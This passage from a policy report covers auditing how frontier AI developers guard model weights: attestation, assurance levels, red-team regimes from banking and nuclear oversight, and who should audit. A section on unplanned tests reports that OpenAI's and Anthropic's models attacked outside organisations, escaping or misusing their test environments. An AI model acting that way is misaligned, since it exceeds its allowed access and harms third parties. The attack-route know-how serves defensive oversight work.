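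For the two-person rule, the software could raise an alarm when:

- a read of the weights has no matching pair of approvals;
- somebody changes the list of approvers or the approval software;
- a new machine gains access to the weights;
- a server stops sending logs.

Without the last alarm, the monitoring screen would look normal after an attacker disabled a server's logs. Monitoring software also can't monitor a machine that isn't connected to it. Auditors should test the software by occasionally attempting an unauthorized read without warning the security team.

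*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would assess slow-moving matters, such as governance and the general state of security, in depth once or twice a year. A training run, a new release or an incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor settings and other things that change from day to day.

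Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to specify the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. It is hard to decide which changes matter. If every software update cancelled a certificate, a frontier developer would hardly ever have a valid one. But if the developer decided what counted as a material change, it could keep an outdated certificate for years. They acknowledge that the field has not agreed on what should trigger a new assessment.

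Expiry conditions are easier to set for a finding about one control than for a finding about a whole company. A finding on the two-person rule could expire after six months, or earlier if the developer replaces the approval software, stores the weights in a new place or discovers an unauthorised read. The auditor could ignore updates to unrelated systems. Six months is a judgement, but it matches the shorter of the two intervals that Brundage and colleagues suggest for in-depth reviews.

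### What a signed chip report proves

Monitoring software usually runs on the developer's own machines, so an intruder or a dishonest employee might alter it. Hardware attestation addresses part of this problem with a cryptographic report from a chip stating which software it is running. In a typical design, it works as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that the chip's owner can't read.
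2. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a short fingerprint of the software it loads. Changing even one character of the software would change the fingerprint.
3. The inspector's computer sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with its secret key.
5. The inspector's computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.

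The random number stops anyone from replaying an old report. If every step succeeds, the inspector has good evidence that a genuine chip loaded the approved software. A developer can also set its key server to release the weights' decryption key only to machines that pass the check, so a machine with altered software cannot read the weights.

The report doesn't show that the approved software is secure. If the software contains a flaw that lets one person approve twice, the fingerprint will still match. An attacker may also take over the software after the chip has measured it. The report doesn't cover people or other machines. The two approvers may be working together, and a second copy of the weights may be on a server that never sends a report. The evidence also depends on the chip being secure, because an attacker who has extracted its secret key can sign false reports.

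Attestation is harder for a training cluster than for a single server. A cluster contains thousands of AI chips as well as ordinary processors, network equipment and storage, and an attacker could get in through any part that doesn't send an attestation report. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host's main processor for part of their protection, so an inspector would need reports from both. The cluster would also need guards or locks to prevent physical attacks.

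Brundage and colleagues cite a test that the software group OpenMined ran with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The test used the protected areas of Nvidia's H100 chips to let each side run an evaluation without seeing the other's secrets, but only on small systems outside normal operations. A regulator in 2026 could reasonably ask for attestation on the servers that hold keys or approve access, but shouldn't yet treat it as proof of what an entire training cluster is doing.

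### Four levels of confidence

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how far outsiders can rely on an audit. The levels describe confidence in the auditor's conclusion, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a developer's security is very poor.

| Level | What auditors can see | What they take on trust | Duration and rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
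|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Models through an interface; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | Most of what the company says | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Security documents, past incidents, samples of logs; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Months; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
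| AAL-3, high | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything, including chips, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Very little, except that nobody has a completely new way to cheat | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

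Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

AAL-1 is too weak for judging whether somebody could steal the weights. Its methods mostly concern how a model behaves, and an auditor who spends three weeks sending questions to a model learns almost nothing about who can copy its files. For the two-person rule, an AAL-1 auditor would probably read the policy and ask a manager about it. An AAL-2 auditor could check a sample of logs and try to get access with only one approval. AAL-2 is meant to detect basic failures of security controls and gaps between policy and practice, so it is the lowest level a regulator should accept for judging the risk of theft. It can still miss sophisticated fraud and problems in systems the auditor did not sample.

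An AAL-3 auditor would get a live feed of reads and approvals and could follow up on anything suspicious. At AAL-4, several independent teams would check the logs, the chips and the buildings, and try to defeat the monitoring. Brundage and colleagues designed this level for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, because both depend on tools that aren't ready. To rule out a hidden training run, for example, auditors would have to account for how the company used its computing power, which is hard to do well. AAL-4 also needs attestation across the hardware, and logging software that has been mathematically proved correct. Its auditors would take some chips apart to look for tampering, which brings back the sampling problem. Destroying 60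 chips and finding no tampering would show only that fewer than 5% had been altered.

The organisational obstacles may be just as serious. A company would have to let outsiders examine anything for years, and someone else would have to pay for AAL-3 audits. AAL-4 would probably require government involvement and security clearances. Brundage and colleagues' dates for both levels assume that significant investment begins soon, so a law requiring either level by a fixed date would be risky.

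### Inspectors as a route to the weights

Giving inspectors more access makes them more useful to a thief. If a developer lets 20 people copy its weights and gives ten auditors the same permission, the number of people a spy could bribe or hack rises by half. An audit firm that works for several developers is an especially attractive target because it keeps records of weaknesses at all of them. These risks are a good reason to be careful about access, though developers can also use them as an excuse to refuse it.

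Most checks of security controls don't require access to the weights. For example, to test whether the system refuses a request with only one approval, an inspector can request a file of random data stored under the same rules as the weights. If the system returns the file, the inspector has found a fault without exposing the weights. The inspector also has to confirm that the rules are the same, since a developer could protect the test file better than the weights. One way is to have the system itself list the rules for both files.

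When auditors need sensitive information, Brundage and colleagues suggest that they work at the company's premises or on monitored, company-issued devices, and that they divide the work so that no auditor sees everything. Companies already do something similar during mergers, when a "clean team" reads a rival's confidential documents but takes no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest.

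A developer should also treat auditors like any other insiders. It should count them among the people with access, apply the two-person rule to them, and close their accounts on the day the inspection ends. The inspection report needs protection too, because a list of unfixed faults would help an attacker. The auditor can keep the details on the developer's premises and publish a shorter version.

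These precautions can conflict with the independence of the audit. A developer that watches everything an inspector does can learn which tests to expect, so Brundage and colleagues want test environments that hide the tests from the company. But if the developer can't see what inspectors do, it can't notice a dishonest one. A sealed log of every command would be a reasonable compromise. The developer could open it only after the inspection, or earlier if an alarm went off and an independent third party agreed.

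If a developer still refuses access, the auditor should ask for a specific reason and offer a safer way to get the same evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. When an inspector is checking the two-person rule, for example, a developer could reasonably refuse to let them copy the weights, but would find it much harder to justify refusing to let them watch an attempt fail because only one person had approved it.

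## What does a red-team exercise prove?

A red-team exercise can prove that somebody could steal a developer's weights, but not that nobody could. If the testers reach the weights, at least one route is open. If they fail, the result shows only that this team didn't get in with the time, methods and help it had. An auditor needs those details to judge how strongly a failed attempt suggests that the weights are secure.

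### Four kinds of test

| Test | How it works | What it might show at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Software looks for known flaws | A storage server lacks a security update |
| Penetration test | People try to exploit flaws, often in a single system | One person can get past the approval service |
| Red-team exercise | People attack the whole organisation, including its staff and procedures, without warning the defenders | An outsider can trick an engineer, reach a research server and copy a checkpoint |
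| Assumed break-in | Testers start with some access, such as an employee's account | Anyone with an engineer's laptop can reach the weights within a week |

The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a guide to testing banks, distinguishes penetration tests from red-team exercises. Penetration tests give a detailed picture of technical flaws, but they don't assess a targeted attack on an organisation's people, processes and technology together.

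Starting from an assumed break-in can save testers weeks of trying to get into the network. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* recommends imitating insiders with extensive access, because defences may be weaker inside a network than at its edge. For an AI developer, this is also the obvious way to test defences against a dishonest engineer.

The terms "penetration test" and "red-team exercise" aren't used consistently. The Bank of England calls its own exercises penetration tests, although they match the description of a red-team exercise. An auditor who reads that a developer "passed a penetration test" should ask what the testers attacked and whether the defenders knew about the test.

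### How regulators test banks

Finance has the most developed red-team regime. UK regulators have used the CBEST scheme since 2014. EU authorities can choose to adopt the ECB's TIBER-EU framework, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes similar tests compulsory for the most important banks, insurers, exchanges and payment firms. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out how the DORA tests work.

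**The scenario.** The bank hires an outside intelligence firm to study who might attack it and what they could find out. The firm proposes scenarios, and the head of the control team, the small group at the bank that manages the test, picks at least three. No more than one can involve an attacker that isn't based on current intelligence. The authority has to approve the intelligence report before the attack begins. The bank pays for the scenarios, but it can't choose an easy opponent on its own. Developers that sign the EU Code of Practice, by contrast, write their own Security Goals.

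The scenarios must include at least one attack each on the confidentiality of information, the integrity of data and the availability of services. An AI developer could adapt this requirement by testing for theft of weights, tampering with training data and sabotage of a training run.

Under DORA, the red team's attack lasts at least 12 weeks. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* suggests about 14 weeks for the testing phase, but this includes planning and review, so the attack itself may be shorter. A whole CBEST assessment usually takes 9 to 12 months.

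Only the control team, the bank's management board, the testers, the intelligence firm and the authority know about a DORA test. The defenders don't find out until it ends, because staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual. Everyone involved refers to the test by a code name where possible. If a defender notices the testers, the control team has to stop the alarm from escalating and propose a way to continue in secret.

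Testers have to obey the law and finish by a deadline, so they can't do everything that a real attacker with months to prepare could. When they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a password, a network connection or information about a system. The authority's test managers have to agree to any leg-up that isn't in the approved plan. As a last resort, testers and defenders can work together for a limited time, which still counts towards the 12-week minimum. A test could therefore meet the minimum even though the defenders knew about it for part of that time.

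The testers finish their report within four weeks of the attack. The defenders then write their own, matching each step of the attack to what they detected and the relevant log entries. The two teams also replay the attack together. Once the authority confirms that both reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to give the authority a summary and a plan for fixing the problems.

The authority then issues an attestation. It has to include the dates, the parts of the business in scope, the number of days the attack lasted and whether the bank used its own staff as testers, but it doesn't have to include whether the testers succeeded. The ECB says a test does not result in a "pass or fail", so the testers could reach every target and the bank would still get its attestation. This makes sense for a scheme meant to help banks improve, but a regulator of AI developers shouldn't accept proof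 that a test took place as proof of security.

CBEST has two further rules that an AI regulator could copy. At the end of a test, the testers tell the regulator what else they think they could have achieved with more time and resources. They must also report any suspicion that the firm manipulated the test, for example by leaving vulnerable systems out of scope, warning the security team or pressing for a favourable report. The standard contract terms let the Bank of England ask for drafts as well as final reports, which makes it harder to soften the findings without the Bank noticing.

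### What the bank tests found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments carried out in 2025. The testers used 469 tactics successfully, an average of 36 per assessment. A tactic is one step in an attack, such as stealing a password or moving from one machine to another.

Many of the weaknesses were basic. Testers exploited unpatched systems, weak passwords, accounts with too many permissions, and helpdesks that did little or nothing to check who was calling. Some staff routinely kept passwords in spreadsheets or open shared folders.

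Two of the findings are especially relevant to model weights. Some firms did not adequately separate their software development systems from the systems that run the business. An AI developer with the same problem could lose its weights through a poorly protected research server. Some firms were also bad at detecting data as it left their networks, which is the last point at which a theft can be stopped.

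These are some of the most closely supervised companies in Britain, and the scheme had been running for more than a decade, so it would be optimistic to assume that AI developers have no such problems. But the published figures don't measure how often a full attack would succeed, because the Bank of England doesn't report how many of the 13 teams reached their main targets or how many tactics failed. The number of successful tactics doesn't settle the question, since a firm could stop an attack at the last step after 40 of them or lose everything after five.

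The firms also rated how well they collect and use intelligence about attackers, and their scores were above target in every area. These scores are consistent with the testers' findings, because a company can know a lot about attackers and still leave passwords in a spreadsheet. A regulator therefore shouldn't use a good score on one aspect of security to predict the outcome of an attack.

### Mock attacks on nuclear sites

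The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, tests guards with mock armed attacks called force-on-force exercises. The mock attackers match the NRC's design basis threat and probe possible weaknesses in the site's defences.

In 2025 the NRC conducted 33 exercises during 18 inspections, one of them at a facility that handles material usable in nuclear weapons. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, 30 exercises were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. Three more were cancelled. The details are in a non-public part of the report so that attackers can't learn from them.

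Unlike the bank tests, these exercises produce a verdict, and their results can be compared across sites because every site faces the same opponent. But they provide little evidence of how a site would fare against attackers stronger than the design basis threat. They can also encourage a site to prepare for that opponent and neglect others, whereas each bank faces scenarios written for it. An AI regulator could use both approaches, testing every developer against one standard scenario and adding others tailored to each company.

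Even the nuclear record is limited statistical evidence. If the 33 exercises were an independent random sample, two ineffective ones would be compatible with a true rate of ineffective exercises of up to about 18%. The evidence for any one site is weaker, because an inspection includes about two exercises on average. A site could do well in both and still have defences that fail against most such attacks.

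Future figures may not be comparable either. In 2026 NRC staff proposed changes to the inspection programme, including the mock attacks, and the Commission approved many of them. Most changes to the wider oversight of reactors were due to take effect on 1 July, so any later change in the results could reflect the new programme rather than better or worse guards.

### Why success and failure don't count equally

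When testers reach a file that stands in for the weights, the developer can't reasonably claim that nobody could reach the weights. One success doesn't show how often attacks would succeed, because even a defence that stops 90% of such attempts fails against one in ten. But if the developer claimed that level of protection and the first attempt succeeded, either the claim was wrong or an event with at most a 10% chance occurred.

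A success can also prove less than it seems if the testers had help. Suppose they fail for five weeks to get in from the internet, the control team then gives them an engineer's account, and they reach the file two days later. The test has shown that a dishonest engineer, or somebody who stole the account, could probably do the same. It hasn't shown that an outsider could get the account, although that is little reassurance if the company has hundreds of engineers.

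Fixing the route the testers used doesn't make the developer secure, because the testers may have stopped looking for other routes once they succeeded. The developer should have them repeat the attack after the repair and then try a different one.

The formula used earlier for sampling machines also gives an upper limit on the success rate when every independent red-team attempt has failed. At 95% confidence, the limit for an attacker of the same strength is 95% after one failure, 63% after three and 26% after ten. A single failed attempt is therefore compatible with a system that almost any similar team would break into.

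Few companies will ever have ten results. TIBER-EU tests are usually three years apart because of the cost and effort involved, so the tenth would come 27 years after the first. By then the company would have changed so much that the results would effectively describe several different companies.

Three scenarios in one exercise aren't three independent tests, because the same people carry them out with the same tools in the same few months. If the testers don't know how to attack a particular storage system, they will probably fail against it in all three. Counting each scenario as a separate attempt would therefore make a developer's figure look better than the evidence supports.

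If two testing firms each make five failed attempts, and every attempt by the same firm would end the same way, the ten failures count as only two, and the limit is 78% instead of 26%. This is a good reason to hire different testers each time, which the Bank of England strongly encourages. The Bank also plans to question firms that keep the same testers.

Real attackers' attempts aren't independent either. An intruder who fails in March may have learned which software the developer uses and return in June with a better plan. Meanwhile, the defenders may have fixed the weakness or grown careless after a few quiet months. An attacker might also wait until the security team is busy with a new release. No formula based on repeated identical attempts can capture this, so the percentages above are best used to reject overconfident claims.

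### How testers compare with real attackers

The DORA rules require an outside test team to have a manager with at least five years' experience and two testers with at least two years each. Banks often hire more people, and in exceptional cases they can use a less qualified team if they manage the risk. The table compares the smallest standard team with RAND's classes of attacker. It assumes that "several months" means three months, "several years" means three years, and a tester costs $10,000 a week.

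| | People and time | Working weeks | Labour, relative to the test | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest DORA test | 3 people, 12 weeks | 36 | 1 | $360,000 |
| OC3, such as a criminal syndicate | 10 people, 3 months | 130 | 4 times | Up to $1 million |
| OC4, a standard state operation | 100 people, 1 year | 5,200 | 144 times | Up to $10 million |
| OC5, a top-priority state operation | 1,000 people, 3 years | 156,000 | 4,300 times | Up to $1 billion |

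A team of three has more people and time than the lone professional in class OC2. If the team fails without help, that is some evidence, though only weak evidence, that the developer could stop such a person. A larger or longer test could match the attackers in OC3. That class also includes insiders, whom testers can imitate by starting with an employee's account.

The gap to state attackers is too large to close this way. At the assumed rate, hiring 100 testers for a year would cost $52 million. Highly capable state attackers were among the attackers testers imitated most often in the 2025 CBEST assessments, but a team that copies a state's methods doesn't have its staff, time or stock of unknown software flaws. A report that a developer "withstood a simulated state attack" should therefore not count as evidence that the developer has reached SL4.

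Testers also have to leave out some of the methods that RAND's experts worried about. They can't blackmail an engineer's family, and they are unlikely to spend two years working undercover at a supplier. The Bank of England notes that its tests may not cover physical attacks and that ethical or legal reasons can rule out other scenarios. TIBER-EU testers may try to enter a building to reach the network or plant a device, but only with the company's consent and within the law. If testers didn't try bribery, their failure to break in doesn't show whether bribery would work.

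Leg-ups can make up for some of these limits. Instead of spending a year looking for an unknown flaw in the login system, testers can ask the control team to let them in as if they had found one. The developer can then test each layer of defence on the assumption that the one before it has failed:

1. The testers start on the internet and try to get into the office network.
2. They receive an ordinary employee's account and try to reach the research systems.
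3. They receive a senior engineer's account and try to read a file stored under the same rules as the weights.
4. They receive the file inside the protected network and try to get it out past the limit on outgoing data.

If the testers fail at the fourth step, the developer has useful evidence about the limit, whichever attacker might later reach it. The result still falls well short of showing that a state couldn't steal the weights, because these testers may know less about attacking network hardware than a state's specialists, and a state might carry the file out on a drive. But an auditor can combine the result with a measurement of the limit itself, and the two together are more useful than a general claim about states.

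Failed attacks can also provide useful measurements. If the testers copied a file for three days before anyone noticed, the auditor has a measured detection time, even if the defenders eventually stopped them. A test in which the defenders respond quickly provides more evidence about security than one in which the testers run out of time.

### What changes when AI can attack networks

Three people using an AI system as capable as OpenAI's Astra, whether they are red-teamers or criminals, can probably do work that would have taken many more people in 2025.

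AI could make testing much cheaper. Suppose it cuts the human labour in a test from 36 working weeks to four. A developer could then run nine tests for the price of one, and nine independent failed attacks would reduce the upper limit on the success rate from 95% to 28%. But nine runs of the same model aren't independent. If the model misses a certain kind of flaw, it may miss it in every run, and the developer will have paid for nearly the same test nine times. Varying the models, human teams and starting points across runs would help.

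Results will also go out of date faster. The expiry conditions that Brundage and colleagues propose mostly concern changes at the developer, such as a new release, but a red-team result can go out of date even if nothing at the developer changes. A route that was too laborious for the testers in spring could become easy in autumn, once anyone can pay to use a more capable model. Three years between tests is therefore far too long, and cost is a weaker excuse for waiting that long if AI does much of the work.

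A sensible response is to keep a list of the attacks that failed. Under DORA, the testers' report must include the attack paths they tried without success. An AI developer could have testers retry those paths whenever a substantially better model appears, without waiting for the next full exercise. The DORA rules also let a bank include one scenario based on a threat that doesn't exist yet, and an AI developer could use such a scenario to prepare for attackers with next year's models.

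The best model for attacking networks may be one that a frontier developer hasn't released. Outside testers without that model could be less capable than thieves will be a few months later. A regulator could therefore ask the developer to let the testers use its strongest model in a controlled setting.

The model could attack something it shouldn't. Bank tests take place on live systems, where even careful human testers can cause a crash or expose data. The European Commission bans testers from adding systems to the test without permission and requires kill switches that limit a test's scope and dates. These precautions matter even more for an AI agent, which can act faster than its supervisors can follow. The developer should check that the kill switch works before the test begins.

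### Unplanned tests

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models attacked three other organisations. These attacks are unplanned evidence about how well the two companies isolate and monitor their models.

Like a successful red-team exercise, the OpenAI incident proves that at least one route led out of an environment that should have contained the models. For Anthropic, an auditor would first have to establish whether the test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet. If it was, the isolation failed. If the company had connected it on purpose, the problem was that nobody stopped the models from misusing the connection.

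Neither case shows that somebody could have taken the weights. The machines used for the tests may have been on a separate network from the ones that store weights, with different rules for outgoing data. An auditor should find out how much the two networks share. If the same team manages both with the same software, a mistake in one makes a similar mistake in the other more likely.

Unplanned incidents have some advantages as evidence. Nobody chose an easy scope, warned the defenders or edited the scenario to produce a good result. They also show how staff behave when they don't know that anyone will review their work. The most useful part is the timeline:

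- When did the unauthorised activity begin?
- When did the first alarm go off, and did anybody act on it?
- Did the developer or the victim notice first?
- How long did it take to stop the activity and establish what the models had reached?

If a developer's own alarm stopped an agent within minutes, its isolation failed but its monitoring worked well. If the developer learned of the incident from the victim, both failed. Virkkunen has remarked that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This is a reason to check the developer's logs instead of relying on its account, but it doesn't show how either company performed in a particular case.

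The number of known incidents is much less informative. It depends on how many tests a company runs, how carefully it looks for incidents and how much it discloses. A developer with three reported incidents may have better monitoring than one with none, so a regulator who ranked companies by this number would reward those that don't look for incidents.

A lack of escapes is also weak evidence that the isolation works. The models may have had no reason to escape, or may have lacked a skill that the next generation will have. To test the isolation, a developer has to assign people or models to try to get out.

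### What a red-team report has to state

The DORA rules are a good starting point for a report on an AI developer. They cover most of what happened during the attack but give much less detail on the attackers' strength.

| The report should state | Why it matters | Must the testers' report include it under DORA? |
|---|---|---|
| Each target, and whether the testers reached it | A general verdict can hide a serious loss | Yes |
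| Routes that worked and routes that failed | The developer can fix the first and retest the second | Yes |
| All help from the developer, with dates | It separates what testers achieved alone from what they were given | Yes, but not the dates |
| Departures from the plan | Late changes can make a test easier to survive | Yes |
| When defenders noticed each step and what they did | This gives a measured detection time | Partly; the defenders' own report adds detections and log entries |
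| Systems and methods left out, with reasons | A failure says nothing about what nobody tried | Partly; the bank's summary explains which functions it excluded |
| Number of testers, their experience, working weeks and budget | Readers can compare them with a class of attacker | No |
| AI models used, and their versions | Readers can judge when the result has gone out of date | No, only the techniques |
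| Who knew about the test, and from when | Forewarned defenders do better | No |
| What the testers could have done with more time | It helps readers interpret a failure | No, though CBEST testers give this opinion |

Some of this information is sensitive, so a public version can leave out the attack routes and system names. The team's size, the length of the test and the help the team received would be of little use to a thief, so the developer has no good reason to withhold them.

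A usable conclusion for the earlier example might read: "Three testers, using AI models available in May 2026, attacked the company for 12 weeks without the defenders' knowledge. They tried for five weeks to get in from the internet and failed. With an engineer's account, they took two days to reach a file stored under the same rules as the weights, then copied it for three days before anyone noticed. They did not attempt bribery or physical entry." A reader could tell from this that the company has an urgent problem with insiders, and that the test doesn't support any claim about state attackers.

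## Who should do the checking, and who should see the results?

A regulator can demand access to a developer's systems but has few specialists. A private auditor can hire more specialists but usually depends on the developer for its fee. Intelligence and defence agencies know the most about how states attack, but developers may not want to give them access. These groups therefore have to divide the checking between them. They also have to decide how much to publish, since a list of weaknesses would help someone trying to steal the weights.

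### Four ways to organise the checking

The four governance models that Mitch and colleagues outline differ mainly in who checks the developer and what happens if it fails.

| Model | How the developer is checked | Sanctions | Security | Compliance | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | Government inspections and attack tests; reports from developers and whistleblowers | Fines, suspended operations, public naming | High | High | High |
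| Authorisation for federal use | Audits by an accredited private assessor; regular scans | Loss of the right to supply federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Audits by an outside firm; regular scans | Loss of the certificate, public naming | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | No compulsory check; government testers by invitation | None | Low | Low | Low |

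Under the first model, Congress would give an institute in the US Commerce Department power over developers of high-risk AI models. Developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours and submit figures every quarter, such as the time they took to detect intruders. A developer that failed an inspection might get 30 days to fix a critical fault and 90 days to fix a moderate one.

Fines for critical violations would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2% of annual revenue. A company with revenue of $20 billion would reach that cap after 78 days. For a start-up with revenue of $100 million, the cap would be $2 million, well below the $10 million starting fine. Such a company would probably worry more about the power to halt training.

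The strictest checks in this scheme would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer whose largest model used 5 × 10²⁵ operations would face a yearly audit but wouldn't have to plan for attacks by states.

The second model would cover only developers that want federal business. They would choose their own assessor from an accredited list and renew their authorisation about every two years. AI models that handle secret government data would need protection equivalent to SL5, which RAND considered unattainable in 2024, so for now the government would have to lower the requirement or do without those AI models.

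In the third model, committees that include the developers would write the rules, accredit the auditors and decide who passes. The US electricity industry once ran a voluntary scheme of this kind, but some companies didn't fully follow its standards. The industry body asked for legal powers and got them in 2005. Even so, government reviewers later found that its cybersecurity rules left out some recognised good practice.

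Government schemes can fail too. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and nobody could enforce the programme after the law behind it expired in 2023.

Mitch and colleagues could not establish which existing regime produces the best security, because there is too little public data on how well the regulated organisations resist attacks. Their ratings don't show how many thefts each oversight model would prevent. There is better evidence that independent checks improve compliance. When the US health department began auditing a sample of health care organisations instead of relying on their self-assessments, it found that many lacked basic safeguards.

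### How much can a small regulator check?

The health department also has too much to check. Its privacy rules cover more than a million organisations. Between 2010 and 2023 its investigative staff shrank by 30%, while complaints and data breaches rose sharply. At one point it had 60 investigators, or one for about every 17,000 organisations. In 2024 its inspector general found that the department's audits were too narrow to judge whether health records were properly protected.

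The EU's AI Office has far fewer companies to watch. It employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. The figures come from Virkkunen, who told a member of the European Parliament that most of these staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. If 5 to 15 developers have models with systemic risk, the unit has roughly three to eight people per developer.

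That is still not many people for such detailed work. They also have to assess what models can do, read the developers' reports and follow up incidents. If ten of them worked only on the theft of weights at ten developers, each developer would get one person. The smallest standard red team for a European bank has three people for 12 weeks. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, provides some support, and the Commission can appoint outside experts, but its own staff could hardly inspect every developer in depth each year.

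A regulator should therefore concentrate on what private auditors can't do. It can set the same assumed attacker and pass marks for every developer, compel a reluctant developer to give access, and compare results across companies. It can also repeat a few checks itself to see whether the private auditors did them properly.

Delay is a serious objection to making a small office approve everything. FedRAMP fell so far behind that some federal agencies used cloud services it hadn't authorised. An AI regulator with a similar backlog would either hold up models that were adequately protected or come under pressure to approve models without checking them properly. The regulator could reduce the problem by letting developers continue while they wait for routine reviews, unless an earlier inspection had found a critical fault.

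### Who pays the private auditor?

Private firms can pay specialists more than a government usually can, and they can grow faster. But a developer that dislikes an audit can hire a different firm the next year. This pressure on auditors is especially strong in AI because there are so few possible clients. If an audit firm earns $1 million a year from each of four developers, losing one costs it a quarter of its income.

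Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- auditors disclose all their financial relationships with developers;
- standard contract terms make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient auditor;
- people who move between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction, observe a cooling-off period;
- an accreditation programme certifies auditors at different levels and for particular specialities;
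- a separate body checks the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

The last of these would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States. It would be a non-profit that writes its own standards, subject to final government approval. Brundage and colleagues hope this would combine public authority with the speed of the private sector. The body would have to redo parts of real audits, because even a highly qualified auditor can overlook a forgotten backup server.

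Some of these researchers work for organisations that test AI systems or could sell related services, such as the product-testing company UL Solutions, so they may benefit if auditing becomes common. But their proposals would also restrict auditors, which makes the proposals harder to dismiss as self-serving.

Many of the people who understand how to secure a frontier training cluster have worked at one of a handful of companies. A broad cooling-off period would exclude them just when Illinois's new audit duty increases demand for auditors. A narrower rule could stop people from auditing a former employer for two years but let them audit other developers, provided they sell any shares that would give them an interest in the result. If no single firm has enough expertise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that several work together or hire subcontractors.

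Even with these safeguards, the developer still pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying. For example, the regulator could appoint the auditors and pay them from a levy on all frontier developers. Ten audits a year at $1 million each would require a levy of $10 million a year. The developers would still bear the cost, but none could dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome finding. A developer would need a limited right to object, for example if the proposed auditor also advised its main competitor.

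Insurers could also pay for the checking, since they lose money when a client's security is worse than the client claims. But they would mostly care about losses they cover. A stolen model that helps a foreign army might cost an insurer nothing, so the insurer's auditors would have little reason to look for that risk.

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers, because a $1 million audit adds less than 1% to the cost of a model that already costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It is a stronger objection for small companies, and a good reason to limit the most expensive checks to models whose theft would be dangerous. The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve, because higher pay can draw specialists from one firm to another much faster than new ones can be trained.

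### Agencies that know how states attack

The US National Security Agency (NSA) knows more about the latest methods of Chinese and Russian intelligence than a regulator or private auditor is likely to. Some government red teams use classified reports to imitate particular states, and have experience attacking isolated networks without damaging them. The NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) already test some private organisations for free, and Mitch and colleagues recommend extending this help to AI developers.

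Government red teams can also spend longer on each test. CISA's red team spent eight months on a single federal agency, while Mitch and colleagues found that commercial tests typically last two or three months. But at CISA's pace, one team would need almost seven years to test ten developers one after another. Government red teams already struggle to recruit and keep staff, and CISA's team lost people in early 2025.

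Developers may also refuse to let government testers in, because they have trade secrets and customers' data to protect and because a weakness they show to one part of the government could lead another to investigate them. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with exercises in which the testers work openly with the company's defenders. These would build trust and find faults, but they wouldn't show whether the defenders could detect a secret attack.

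More seriously, an intelligence agency has interests of its own. If its testers discover an unknown flaw in widely used software, the agency may want to keep it secret and use it against foreign targets. The test agreement should therefore require the testers to tell the developer about every flaw they use or find. Secrecy can also hinder an audit, because the testers may be unable to explain how they knew where to look. They could still report which file they reached and what the developer should change.

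Regulators outside the United States may not want to rely on American agencies, and a European developer might reasonably see the NSA as one of the attackers it has to stop. Each government would need its own testers, or testers from an ally that the developer also trusts.

### Can a developer certify its own building?

The draft SL5 standard raises the question of independence unusually clearly, because it lets a developer approve its own buildings. Thiergart and colleagues base the building requirements on the US government's rules for rooms where people handle highly sensitive intelligence. But they replace the government official who approves such a room with the developer's chief security officer or the site's security manager, and government clearances with the company's own staff clearances.

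The draft does not say how much assurance a security manager's approval gives compared with government approval. There is good reason to doubt that it gives as much, because refusing to approve a new building may delay a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the people who want that run to start can influence the manager's career.

Without secret information, an outside laboratory can measure how much a metal enclosure weakens radio signals, and an outside inspector can check the locks, doors and visitor records. It is much harder to judge whether the specified enclosure would defeat a state's best listening equipment, because the answer may depend on intelligence that no private inspector has. The government could advise on that point without taking over the whole approval. Until it does, an auditor can say that a building meets the specification but should leave open whether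 the specification is sufficient.

### How much should each audience see?

A full report is too dangerous to publish, but readers learn almost nothing from a certificate marked only "passed", not even which attacker the auditor considered. Regulators in other fields have found several ways to publish something in between.

| Example | What the public sees | Weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear regulator | Named operators, their violations and penalties | Some security details could help a thief |
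| US health department | A list of breaches affecting more than 500 people | It appears only after the harm, and counts people rather than stolen models |
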